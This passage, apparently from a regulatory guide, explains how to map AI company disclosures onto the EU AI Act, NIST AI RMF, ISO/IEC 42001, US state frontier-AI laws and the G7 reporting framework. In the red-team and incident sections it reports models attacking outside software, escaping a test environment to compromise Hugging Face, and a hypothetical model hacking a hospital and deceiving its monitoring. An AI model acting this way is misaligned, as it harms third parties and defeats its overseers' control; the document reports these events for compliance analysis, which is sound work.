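In many companies, different teams follow different documents. According to Dhiman, security staff may pursue an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as an extension of their existing work, engineers may use the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, and lawyers may interpret the AI Act in isolation. These companies often end up with several inventories of AI systems and several risk registers. Adding NIST and ISO columns to a crosswalk can bring this work together. But NIST and ISO wrote their documents for different purposes than the Act's, so a match in one column does not imply a match in another.

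### How the NIST framework is built

The framework has four functions. The examples below shorten NIST's wording.

| Function | Subject | Example of a subcategory |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies, roles and culture | 2.3: Executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risks |
| Map | A system's purpose, setting and possible effects | 1.5: The organisation determines and documents its risk tolerance |
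| Measure | Testing and tracking risks | 2.7: The organisation evaluates and documents security and resilience |
| Manage | Deciding what to do about risks, and responding to incidents | 1.1: The organisation determines whether deployment should proceed |

The functions divide into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. According to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), Govern applies to all stages of an organisation's risk management, while companies can apply the other three functions to a particular system or stage of its life. A safety framework will therefore match Govern most often, and a system card will mostly match Measure.

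NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) also says that the framework's actions are not a checklist. Scoring coverage as a percentage of all 72 subcategories would treat optional guidance as mandatory. For finding gaps under the Act, a NIST column beside the Act's rows is better than 72 separate NIST rows.

In July 2024 NIST added a Generative AI Profile. It covers 12 risk areas that generative AI creates or makes worse, and lists more than 200 suggested actions linked to the framework's four functions. When a subcategory is too general for a language model, a mapper can cite one of these actions in the notes.

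NIST is now revising the framework, though its programme page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, shows no draft or publication date. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Most rows of a crosswalk to the Act should remain valid. The clearest target among the categories and subcategories is Govern 3, on workforce diversity, equity and inclusion. Subcategories Govern 3.1 and Map 1.2 also call for demographic diversity. Measure 2.12, on the environmental impact of training, does not mention climate change but could also be affected. It is the natural match for the energy consumption item in Annex XI, so that row is worth checking when the new version appears.

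The framework's name may also cause confusion. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions stay the same for now. The topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), which NIST edited the day after the order, still lists the framework under its original name. Recording the publication number, NIST AI 100-1, avoids this confusion.

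### How ISO/IEC 42001 is built

Clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 set requirements for an organisation's AI management system, from leadership and planning to internal audits and corrective action. Annex A adds 38 controls under nine objectives, on subjects such as data quality, impact assessment and suppliers. Each organisation records in a Statement of Applicability which controls it applies and why it leaves any out, so two certified organisations can have different controls in place.

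ISO/IEC 42001 has the same clause structure as ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, and ISO 9001, the quality standard, so a company that already follows one of them can reuse many of its existing procedures. Clause 6.1 requires a risk assessment, and an impact assessment if a system could seriously affect people or society. The standard does not define which risks are unacceptable. Dhiman explains that this definition has to come from the company's context, its contracts or the law.

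#### What an auditor examines

An auditor from an accredited certification body checks whether the company has the management system the standard requires and follows its own procedures. Typical evidence would include an AI policy, a list of responsibilities, completed risk assessments, results of management reviews and records for the controls in the Statement of Applicability. For red-teaming, the auditor might ask for the testing procedure and proof that staff followed it. The auditor does not repeat the tests or decide whether the model was safe enough to release.

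An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is typically valid for three years, with a surveillance audit each year. Under Clause 4.3, the company determines the scope of its management system, so a certificate could cover one product line and leave out the team that trains the company's most capable models. A crosswalk that cites a certificate should record the legal entity, the scope, the expiry date and the version of the Statement of Applicability. Without the scope, a reader cannot tell whether the certificate applies to the model being assessed.

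### Being "informed by" a standard

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how much the wording of a claim matters. It describes OpenAI's approach to frontier risks as "informed by" standards including ISO 42001 and the NIST framework, and the company's security and privacy programme as "aligned with" ISO 27001 and three related standards. It mentions certification only for ISO 27001.

"Informed by" is the weakest of these claims. OpenAI does not state which clauses or subcategories it used, or whether it rejected any, so its statement cannot fill any row in either column. Under the grades used for the Act, the statement counts only as mentioning the subject. "Aligned with" is stronger because it describes a whole programme, but the company is assessing itself. If a company claims certification, a customer can ask to see the certificate and check its scope.

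ISO 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 are also easy to confuse because their numbers look similar. OpenAI's ISO 27001 certification covers information security, so it can support the cybersecurity rows for Article 55, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI has an ISO/IEC 42001 management system.

NIST does not offer certification for its framework. A company can describe how its practices correspond to the subcategories, and a customer can ask for the records behind that description. If a company's document claims that it is "NIST AI RMF certified", readers have reason to doubt the rest of the document.

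### The crosswalks on NIST's website

NIST (2023) calls alignment with international standards a top priority, and its website lists crosswalks between the framework and other documents. Users of the framework submit these crosswalks, according to NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page, although people often call them official. NIST staff check that each one reflects the framework accurately, but a listing does not mean that NIST endorses the other document or that either document fully covers the other.

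The only listed crosswalk that includes the EU AI Act is a NIST draft from January 2023, more than a year before the EU adopted the law. It compares the Commission's proposal with the framework's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as safety and fairness. The entries consist of one- or two-word terms, such as "Security; Cybersecurity; Resilient" for "Secure and Resilient", and none of them cites an article. The draft is of no use for a crosswalk to Article 53 or 55.

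The crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001, which NIST lists as Microsoft's work, is far more detailed. Microsoft matched all 72 subcategories to clauses of the standard or to sections of Annex B, which gives guidance on the controls in Annex A and follows the same numbering. Three things limit its value:

- Microsoft used the final draft of the standard, so a mapper needs to check the clause numbers and titles against the published text.
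- The entries have no relation or grade. Govern 4.3 alone has nine matches, and nothing shows which of them matters most.
- A few entries look like mistakes. One row gives the title of B.2.2 as "Customers", while other rows give it as "AI policy". Another matches the documentation of test sets to "Communication of incidents".

Microsoft also left no subcategory blank, so the table does little to show where the two documents differ. *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 and NIST AI RMF* (2025), from the US standards committee INCITS, compares the framework with ISO's guidance on AI impact assessments and leaves eight of the 19 categories unmatched, including all four under Manage. Those blanks are informative because an impact assessment can describe a harm without settling what the company should do about it.

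A third approach records how close each match is. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) matches the NIST framework to a catalogue of security controls and gives each pair a set relation and a score. Govern 1, for example, is a subset of one control (score 10) and intersects with another (score 8). The catalogue is neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the Act, but the same format would make Microsoft's table much easier to use.

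### Three passages carried across the columns

The following table lists three items from OpenAI's disclosures with the closest match in each document. For ISO/IEC 42001, it gives the Annex A numbers, which an auditor would recognise from the Statement of Applicability.

| Disclosure | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A red-team result for GPT-6 Astra | Measure 2.6 | A.6.2.4, verification and validation | Article 55(1)(a) |
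| The rule on approving a release | Govern 2.3 and Manage 1.1 | Clause 5.1, leadership; A.6.2.5, deployment | Article 55(1)(b), in part |
| The incident response plan | Govern 4.3 and Manage 4.3 | A.8.4, communication of incidents | Article 55(1)(c) |

#### The red-team result

In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking test, Astra sometimes attacked outside software projects. Measure 2.6 calls for regular evaluation of safety risks, and the test is evidence of that. But Measure 2.6 also calls for a demonstration that the system is safe and that its remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance. The result is evidence against a match on this second requirement until OpenAI shows that its safeguards deal with the behaviour. A cell containing only "Measure 2.6" would omit this difference and the failure rate. It would also omit that an outside body ran the test, which belongs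 under Measure 1.3, on independent assessors.

Microsoft lists four matches in the ISO standard for Measure 2.6, and the best is verification and validation. This category doesn't show that the test was adversarial, because it also covers ordinary checks that a system works as specified. The test result is also weak evidence about the quality of the process, since a test that uncovers alarming behaviour may be a sign that the company's checks are working.

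A mapper who started from Measure 2.7, on security and resilience, would have reached a different result. Microsoft lists seven matches for it, including "AI roles and responsibilities" but not verification and validation.

Neither the title nor the purpose of the ISO control refers to the systemic risks covered by Article 55(1)(a), so the mapper has to go back to the system card to make this match.

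#### The rule on approving a release

OpenAI's rule prohibits deploying a model whose remaining risk is too high, and its leadership approved Astra after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. The NIST framework divides this process between Govern 2.3, which covers who takes responsibility, and Manage 1.1, which covers the decision on whether to proceed. Neither subcategory calls for a separate body to give advice first, so the mapping doesn't show that the recommendation came before the approval.

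Microsoft matches Govern 2.3 to the ISO clauses on leadership, policy and management review. A management review covers the performance of the whole management system, so a company could pass it without anyone discussing a particular model. For Manage 1.1, Microsoft lists controls on responsible use, design and validation but leaves out "AI system deployment", the control with the most relevant title, which the table above adds. The ISO column still says that leaders are committed and that the company manages deployment, but it no longer includes the condition that would stop a release.

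In the Act's column, OpenAI's rule is listed as partial support for the duty to mitigate systemic risks, because Article 55 does not specify who must approve a release. The rule's closest matches are in the Code of Practice, under Measure 4.2 on deciding whether to proceed and Measure 8.1 on responsibility.

#### The incident procedure

OpenAI's plan covers how staff detect an incident, judge its severity, investigate its cause and, where the law requires it, report to the authorities within the deadline.

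Manage 4.3 has much the same stages but different recipients, calling for companies to inform "relevant AI actors, including affected communities". NIST uses the OECD's definition of AI actors as people and organisations that play an active role in an AI system's life cycle, which a regulator does not obviously fit. Manage 4.3 therefore leaves out the authorities. It also leaves out the deadline, and it adds a requirement to inform affected communities, which OpenAI's published plan does not mention.

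Microsoft matches "Communication of incidents" to Govern 4.3 but not to Manage 4.3. "External reporting" may not be a good substitute, because Microsoft mostly lists it beside subcategories on feedback from users and other outsiders, which suggests that it covers reports coming in to the company. Microsoft gives only the titles of the controls, so a mapper needs the standard itself, which ISO sells, to find out who must receive what information.

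For Article 55(1)(c), the mapper then has to add back what the other two columns left out: the legal meaning of "serious incident", the AI Office as recipient, and the requirement to report without undue delay. OpenAI notes that its plan uses definitions "optimized for operational decision-making" and checks separately whether an incident is reportable. That is sensible, but it means that a match on the word "incident" is only weak evidence that the plan corresponds to the Article.

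#### Why the columns cannot be chained

Matching a disclosure to the NIST framework and taking the other matches from published crosswalks would save time, but it can produce false matches, because two texts that each overlap with a third need not overlap with each other. For example, the red-team result overlaps with Measure 2.7, which Microsoft matches to roles and responsibilities, but the result has nothing to do with roles. Chaining matches is safe only where the texts in every link are equivalent, or where each text falls wholly within the next. Published crosswalks rarely show whether either condition holds, so they are best for finding candidates. Each final match should rest on a direct comparison of the passage with the requirement.

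### Dhiman's comparison

Dhiman's August 2026 paper is the fullest attempt so far to explain why such matches go wrong. It criticises the usual three-column crosswalk for implying that the documents can replace one another. Erdal Ozkaya's *AI Governance Crosswalk* (2026) takes that approach. Ozkaya calls the Act the law, the NIST framework the method and ISO/IEC 42001 the proof, and advises companies to "let each control answer all three at once".

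Dhiman separates five layers on which the documents can agree or differ. In the paper's example, the principle of protection against discrimination (normative purpose) leads to a company's fairness policy (governance subject), a method for measuring bias (risk logic), a legal duty under Article 10 (control architecture) and a completed bias evaluation (evidence and assurance). Two documents may match on one layer but not on another. For instance, all three call for a response to incidents, but an ISO auditor wants records of the procedure and the AI Office wants a report.

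Dhiman groups the content into eight domains and expects them to stay stable as deadlines and details change. The table's last column, which is not part of Dhiman's scheme, gives the closest provision for a general-purpose model with systemic risk.

| Domain | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | AI Act, according to Dhiman | Closest provision for a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Govern | Clauses 4 and 5 | Article 17 | Code, Commitment 8 |
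| Risk and impact assessment | Map, Measure | Clause 6.1 | Article 9 | Article 55(1)(b) |
| Data | Map, Measure | Data controls | Article 10 | Article 53(1)(a) and (d) |
| Transparency and records | Accountable and transparent | Documented information | Articles 11–13 and 50 | Article 53(1)(a) and (b) |
| Human oversight | Govern | Oversight controls | Article 14 | No direct equivalent |
| Robustness, accuracy and security | Safe, secure, reliable | Lifecycle and security controls | Article 15 | Article 55(1)(a) and (d) |
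| Monitoring | Manage | Clauses 9 and 10 | Articles 72 and 73 | Article 55(1)(c) |
| Value chain and general-purpose AI | Value chain | Supplier controls | General-purpose AI duties | Article 53(1)(b) |

Dhiman's own column is almost entirely about high-risk systems. All the duties for general-purpose models share one cell with the supply chain. Someone who looked up a system card's security tests in this table would find Article 15, which does not apply to the model, and miss Article 55. The domains are still useful for sorting evidence, but a model developer needs to replace most of the articles.

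#### Do the three differences hold up?

According to Dhiman, better mapping cannot remove the differences in legal status, in what the documents govern and in how they define risk.

Legal status is the easiest difference to confirm, since only the Act is binding and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption of conformity with it. However, lawmakers can give a voluntary document legal effect. Colorado's 2024 AI law, for example, recognised both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a legal defence, until the state replaced that law in May 2026 and dropped the provision. A crosswalk should therefore record legal status by jurisdiction and date.

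Dhiman contrasts the Act's focus on systems and the companies responsible for them with ISO's focus on the organisation. The release rule shows why this difference matters, since a developer can run its management system well and still make a bad decision about one model. But the contrast is not absolute, because Article 17 of the Act also imposes an organisational duty, a quality management system. ISO's clauses on leadership and resources also come quite close to Commitment 8 of the Code, so a developer with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might reuse more of its evidence there than anywhere else in the Code.

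The argument about risk also needs adjusting for general-purpose models. Dhiman points out that the Act classifies a system as high-risk because its purpose is on a list, whereas under the NIST framework the company measures risk in context. A credit-scoring system is high-risk under the Act even if its measured risk is low. Similarly, when a model passes the Act's threshold for training compute, the law presumes systemic risk before anyone has tested the model. But the Code then requires evaluations, risk estimates and tiers, which is much closer to NIST's method than to a list. Dhiman's advice to record the legal classification and the measured risk separately, and never to average them, works for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

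#### What the paper has not tested

Dhiman built the scheme by reading and coding documents, and states that it is conceptual and has not been tested in field studies or controlled experiments. Dhiman illustrates it with two high-risk systems, a tool that sorts medical scans for radiologists and a credit-scoring system. Neither example shows how the scheme would handle a frontier model with hundreds of possible uses.

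Nobody has measured the promised savings either, though it is reasonable to believe that a shared system saves effort. Dhiman proposes that future work compare a unified programme with separate ones by counting duplicated controls and the gaps each approach finds.

Dhiman's example of the medical tool looks optimistic. In it, a single risk exercise produces both the outputs of NIST's Map and Measure functions and an impact assessment under ISO/IEC 42005. But the INCITS crosswalk leaves two categories within those functions blank: the risks of third-party components, and the choice of suitable methods and metrics. A company that followed only the ISO guidance when writing its single document would probably have to add both.

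### One evidence base with separate grades

Companies still have good reason to keep the evidence in one place. OpenAI corrected some of Astra's health scores after publishing the system card. A company with one copy of its test results can make such a correction once, instead of tracking down copies in separate files for its auditor, customers and lawyers. Contradictory files are also embarrassing when a regulator asks for documents. Dhiman recommends a single register that links each piece of evidence to every requirement it supports, which should also make it easier to spot requirements with no evidence.

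Using one document for several frameworks works less well for promises than for records. A test report describes something that happened, so its content can stay the same for every reader. But a policy that serves several laws may settle on wording cautious enough to be safe under all of them, such as OpenAI's use of "may" when discussing outside experts.

The case against Ozkaya's "all three at once" is that a file linked to several requirements in a register can fully satisfy one and barely address another. The table grades OpenAI's published account of the Astra hacking test, taken alone.

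| Requirement | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| NIST Measure 2.6 | Partial | An evaluation took place, but the file does not show that the remaining risk is tolerable |
| ISO/IEC 42001, A.6.2.4 | Partial | One result, without the company's testing procedure |
| Article 55(1)(a), conduct adversarial testing | Partial | A completed test by an outside body, covering only some systemic risks |
| Article 55(1)(a), document it | Partial | A summary, without the full test records |
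| Article 55(1)(b), mitigate the risks | Unmatched | The file describes the behaviour but no safeguard against it |

Four of the five grades are the same, but OpenAI would need to add something different in each case. It would need a judgement on the remaining risk for the NIST row and a written procedure for the ISO row. For the Act's rows, it would need its own tests, fuller records and evidence of safeguards. A single tick against "red-teaming" would hide these differences, and an ISO auditor's approval of the procedure would fill only one of the gaps.

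A workable register therefore stores each file once but has a separate row for each requirement, with a grade, a reason and a review date. When NIST publishes its revision, the company can recheck only the NIST rows. When an ISO certificate expires, it no longer supports the ISO rows, but the expiry doesn't affect the value of a test report linked to Article 55.

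## Adding US state laws and the G7 reporting framework

California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 directly bind developers of advanced models, unlike the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. A crosswalk to the AI Act now needs columns for these state laws because developers have begun to write one document for several governments, as OpenAI did with its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

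The columns also show which commitments are enforceable. SB 53 does not itself require developers to withhold a model that is too dangerous, and New York's legislature dropped such a requirement from the RAISE Act, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. But OpenAI's published framework rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk is too high, and SB 53 makes that commitment enforceable. A crosswalk should therefore note whether each commitment appears in a document that state law makes binding.

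### Who the laws cover and what they require

New York's law copies much of California's, as Gluck shows in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*. The table also draws on METR's guide and, for the EU penalty, on WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 |
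| Training operations | More than 10^25, with exceptions | More than 10^26 | As California, for models developed, deployed or operated in New York | As California |
| Annual revenue | No threshold | Over $500 million for most duties | As California | As California |
| For the public | Training summary; summaries of the framework and Model Report where necessary | Framework; a transparency report with each new frontier model | As California | As California, plus an audit summary and redacted audit report |
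| For an authority | Full framework, Model Report, incident reports | Incident reports; a summary of risks from internal use every three months | As California, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | As California, plus a disclosure statement |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Similar to California |

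For a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum EU fine would be €600 million, far more than any single state penalty. The crosswalk should mark the duties in the New York and Illinois columns "not yet in force" as of December 2026.

Because the thresholds differ, a company can have duties for a model in the EU but none in the states. Suppose a company with $600 million in revenue has only trained models with about 5 × 10^25 operations. Its models fall under the AI Act's presumption of systemic risk but are below the state threshold. A company with $100 million in revenue and a model above 10^26 operations has some duties in California, such as reporting incidents, but does not have to publish a framework.

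Outsiders often can't tell whether a model exceeds the state laws' compute threshold. CSIS reports that Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute, listed three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026 and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. These figures are estimates and cover only the models Epoch tracks. The state laws also count compute used for later modifications such as fine-tuning. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra doesn't include training compute, so the mapper should enter "applicability unknown" for that model unless OpenAI confirms elsewhere that the laws apply.

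### When publishing is the duty

The state laws in the crosswalk can require publication itself, which most of the EU provisions do not. SB 53 requires a transparency report before or at deployment, and Gluck notes that a developer may include it in a larger document such as a system card. A system card can therefore serve as the required report in California, even though it cannot replace a Model Report in the EU.

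Every frontier developer must disclose its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the supported languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps they took under their framework. Astra's card covers the additional items for large developers well, but it doesn't list intended uses. If the law covers Astra, the mapper would have to look for that list elsewhere on OpenAI's website.

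California also lets developers redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. Developers must keep the unredacted version for five years and, as far as those concerns permit, describe what they removed. Omissions are therefore easier to interpret in a California framework than in an EU public summary, because the framework should show that something is missing.

METR describes New York's framework requirements as more detailed than California's. Gluck compares the two laws clause by clause and finds that they cover the same ten subjects. The only drafting difference is that California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe how it "handles" each one. The mapper can reuse the ten rows but should grade them separately for each state, since "handles" might require more about what the company does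 in practice.

### The Illinois audit

From 2028, the Illinois law will require every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. METR explains that the auditor checks whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework and published the required transparency reports, but does not assess whether the models are safe.

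If a company's framework promises a test for offensive cyber capabilities before each release, the auditor can check that staff ran the test and that the company published a summary of the result. The company could still pass the audit if the test was too easy.

The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain material deviations and assess its internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, which it must also send to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

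For the EU column, an Illinois audit report would be useful evidence for Measure 1.2 of the Code, on carrying out the framework. The mapper would first have to check that the audited framework is the one the company uses in the EU. The report would add much less to the rows on state-of-the-art evaluation or acceptable risk. The audit should not be matched to Appendix 3.5 of the Code, which requires outsiders to test the model, even though CSIS discusses the audit together with third-party model evaluations.

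### Incident definitions and deadlines

Commitment 9 of the Code sets deadlines for the serious incident reports that Article 55(1)(c) requires "without undue delay". The deadlines apply only to signatories.

| Law or code | Incident | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | Same |
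| Code | Death of a person | 10 days | Same |
| Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Same |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
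| All three states | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

Published comparisons differ on some of these entries. CSIS gives the Illinois deadline as 15 days, while METR gives it as 72 hours and cites the section of the statute, so the table follows METR. The law firm Freshfields compares California's deadlines with the AI Act's rule for high-risk systems, under which reports go to national market surveillance authorities. That comparison doesn't help model developers, because their reporting duty is in Article 55.

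The kinds of incident also differ. A "critical safety incident" under the state laws is, broadly, tampering with or theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk. The EU's "serious incident" includes violations of fundamental rights and serious cybersecurity breaches, even if nobody is hurt.

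#### An invented incident

On 1 March 2027, a developer learns that its model has ignored a customer's instructions and broken into a Belgian hospital's computer network. The developer has signed the Code and meets every threshold in the three states. At first, the break-in appears to have hurt nobody and damaged no property. On 4 March, the developer learns that a patient died because the break-in delayed treatment. The dates below assume that the state laws cover harm abroad, which a lawyer would need to confirm.

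| What the developer learns | Code | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March: the break-in | Report by 6 March | No report yet | No report yet |
| 4 March: the death | Report by 10 days later, 14 March | Report by 19 March | Report by 7 March |
| 4 March: other patients are still in danger | No separate deadline | Disclose by 5 March | Disclose by 5 March |

The EU has the earliest deadline for reporting the break-in, while New York and Illinois have the earliest for reporting the death, so a company that built its procedure around the law that seemed strictest overall would miss one of these deadlines.

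The deadlines can change with the details of the incident. If the model had also deceived the developer's monitoring system in a way that showed a materially higher risk, the break-in alone would count as a critical safety incident. A report would then be due by 4 March in New York and Illinois and by 16 March in California. New York's period can also begin before the company is sure that an incident has occurred, because it starts once the company has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that one has.

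The EU also requires more after the first report. METR summarises the Code as calling for updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. A developer that filed its first report on 6 March and resolved the incident on 20 April would owe an update by 3 April and a final report by 19 June. The reports must cover the chain of events, the root cause, any patterns found in monitoring, and the corrective measures. The developer must keep its records for at least five years.

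### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models left a test environment during an internal evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a web page with entries for July, August and September. The company writes that it first understood the event mainly as a security issue, but later concluded that the models had used misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

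That is a substantial disclosure, and a regulator would want to know that the explanation changed. But OpenAI chose what to include and when to publish it. A report under the Code has a fixed recipient, a deadline and required contents, and the company must keep updating it until the incident is resolved. It can also include details that would be unsafe to publish. According to act legal, the Commission's reporting template makes clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for a company to prefer a carefully worded post.

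Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from "a company blog post" (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). According to Herbosch (2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*), OpenAI also notified the AI Office. These accounts can both be true, since OpenAI may have published the post before notifying the office.

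The incident also changes how a mapper should grade the promise in OpenAI's framework to report to "appropriate authorities". That promise was enough for a full match when the crosswalk covered only policy. Now that there has been an incident to report, a full match requires evidence of a completed report, such as its date and recipient. A blog post about the incident supports the rows on tracking and documenting it, but is not sufficient evidence for the row on reporting to the AI Office.

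#### Incidents that a company does not report

Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published in September, shows why one confirmed report is not enough to judge compliance with the whole duty. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a separate incident involving RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers had made that incident public. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' more serious allegations.

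Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. The event may also not have been serious in the legal sense, since the Act leaves the threshold rather unclear. Either way, the crosswalk should name the incident OpenAI reported and list the other as disputed.

#### Whether the Act covers models in testing

OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face incident mainly to a "highly capable, internal-only research model". This matters because the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers have argued this exemption puts testing out of the AI Office's reach. Herbosch concludes that the July incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. 高 writes that two models were involved, so whether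 the incident was reportable could depend partly on whether either was already on the EU market.

California's law, by contrast, requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and incident reports must state whether the incident was connected with such use. But a break-in that harms nobody may still fall outside the law's definition of a critical safety incident. For an event like the one in July, it is unclear whether the EU AI Act covers the model and whether the harm meets California's definition. A single note such as "may not be reportable" would omit this difference between the two laws.

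#### What the AI Office asked for next

Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that by 31 July the Commission was already in talks with the two companies, whose models had broken into other organisations. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic had both voluntarily supplied documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient.

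By November, the Commission was asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how they had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also wanted information about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. A mapper can use these questions as a checklist of evidence to request. A company that writes for a worldwide audience has little reason to list EU effects separately, and an incident count is only useful if the company explains what it counts.

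### The G7 reporting framework

The G7 countries began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and agreed a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) launched a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Organisations fill in a common questionnaire about their practices, and the OECD publishes the answers.

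Twenty organisations took part in the first round of G7 reporting in 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce and Japanese companies such as Fujitsu, NEC and NTT. Some participants do not develop models near the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so their Article 55 rows should be marked "not applicable".

The questionnaire has seven sections.

| Section | Typical subject | Closest EU provision |
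|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | How the organisation classifies risks and tests for them | Article 55(1)(a) and (b) |
| 2. Risk management and information security | Safeguards, data quality, copyright, privacy and security | Articles 53(1)(c) and 55(1)(b) and (d) |
| 3. Transparency reporting | What it publishes about capabilities, limits and suitable uses | Article 53(1)(a) and (b) |
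| 4. Governance and incident management | Staff responsibilities and the handling of incidents | Article 55(1)(c); Code, Commitment 8 |
| 5. Content authentication and provenance | Watermarks and other ways to identify AI content | Article 50, outside the model duties |
| 6. Research and investment | Work on AI safety and social risks | No direct equivalent |
| 7. Human and global interests | Uses of AI for public benefit | No direct equivalent |

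Most answers to the G7 framework will be partial matches at best, because they describe how an organisation works in general rather than a particular model or a completed test. An answer about sharing incident information could support the rows on tracking and documentation, but it would match the row on reporting to the AI Office only if it named that office or clearly included it.

All participants in the framework answer the same questions, so a researcher can compare how two companies describe their security without first working out where each has put the information. For a single company, the answers are mainly useful for finding more detailed documents. The mapper should check when the answers were written, since companies do not update them every time they release a model.

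The OECD also has a common framework for reporting AI incidents, which is easy to confuse with the G7 questionnaire. When the European Commission announced draft incident guidance for high-risk systems, it said it seeks alignment with the incident framework. This statement does not mean the Commission accepts answers to the G7 questionnaire as compliance.

### Recognising another jurisdiction's report

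A developer may have to report the same incident separately to authorities in the EU, California, New York and Illinois. Under mutual recognition, one authority would accept a report written for another. SB 53 already allows a limited version of this, because California's emergency office may designate a federal reporting standard that is at least as strict and let developers follow it instead.

The case for recognition depends on how much the rules have in common. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks and found four shared elements: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. In the first days of an incident, the same few engineers may have to explain the same facts to every authority, and each extra form leaves them less time to contain the damage. Separate reports can also contradict one another as the facts change. A shared account would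 help authorities work together on cross-border incidents, which the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, expects to happen again.

The main objection is that the laws cover different things. CSIS finds that the EU covers more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any current state law, so a California report could leave out a privacy violation that matters in the EU. Accepting the EU report everywhere would also leave gaps, because the states cover some cases of deception before any harm occurs and have a 24-hour rule for imminent danger. The two sets of duties therefore "intersect", in the terms used for comparing passages.

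An open letter described by Uuk argues that the EU's most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to check those claims. If several authorities relied on one company's account, a mistake in it would reach all of them, and each might assume that another had checked it. Recognition could also encourage companies to file first where the questions are easiest.

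Sharing the facts while keeping the legal judgements separate would avoid many of these problems. A common form could record the date, the model, the chain of events and the corrective measures, and a short annex for each authority could cover local effects and whether that authority's definition applies. Each deadline would still apply. Similarly, the AI Office could accept the Illinois audit's findings on whether a company followed its framework but assess the risks itself.

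Congress could change what belongs in these columns before such a system exists. According to CSIS, a bipartisan draft federal bill released in June 2026 would suspend state laws on AI development for three years while keeping several of their core requirements. A crosswalk should give each state its own column and record the date of the legal text, so that a mapper can retire the column without changing the EU grades. Each filing needs its own row until an authority confirms that it accepts a report filed with another authority.

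## Where voluntary reporting and the model duties fail to line up

A passage in a company report can address the same subject as a duty and still be poor evidence that the company meets it. Company reports and the EU's rules for models differ in what they cover, when they apply, who can read them, how firm their wording is and how they change. Each difference can lead to a wrong grade unless the crosswalk has a place to record it.

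### One release or the whole model

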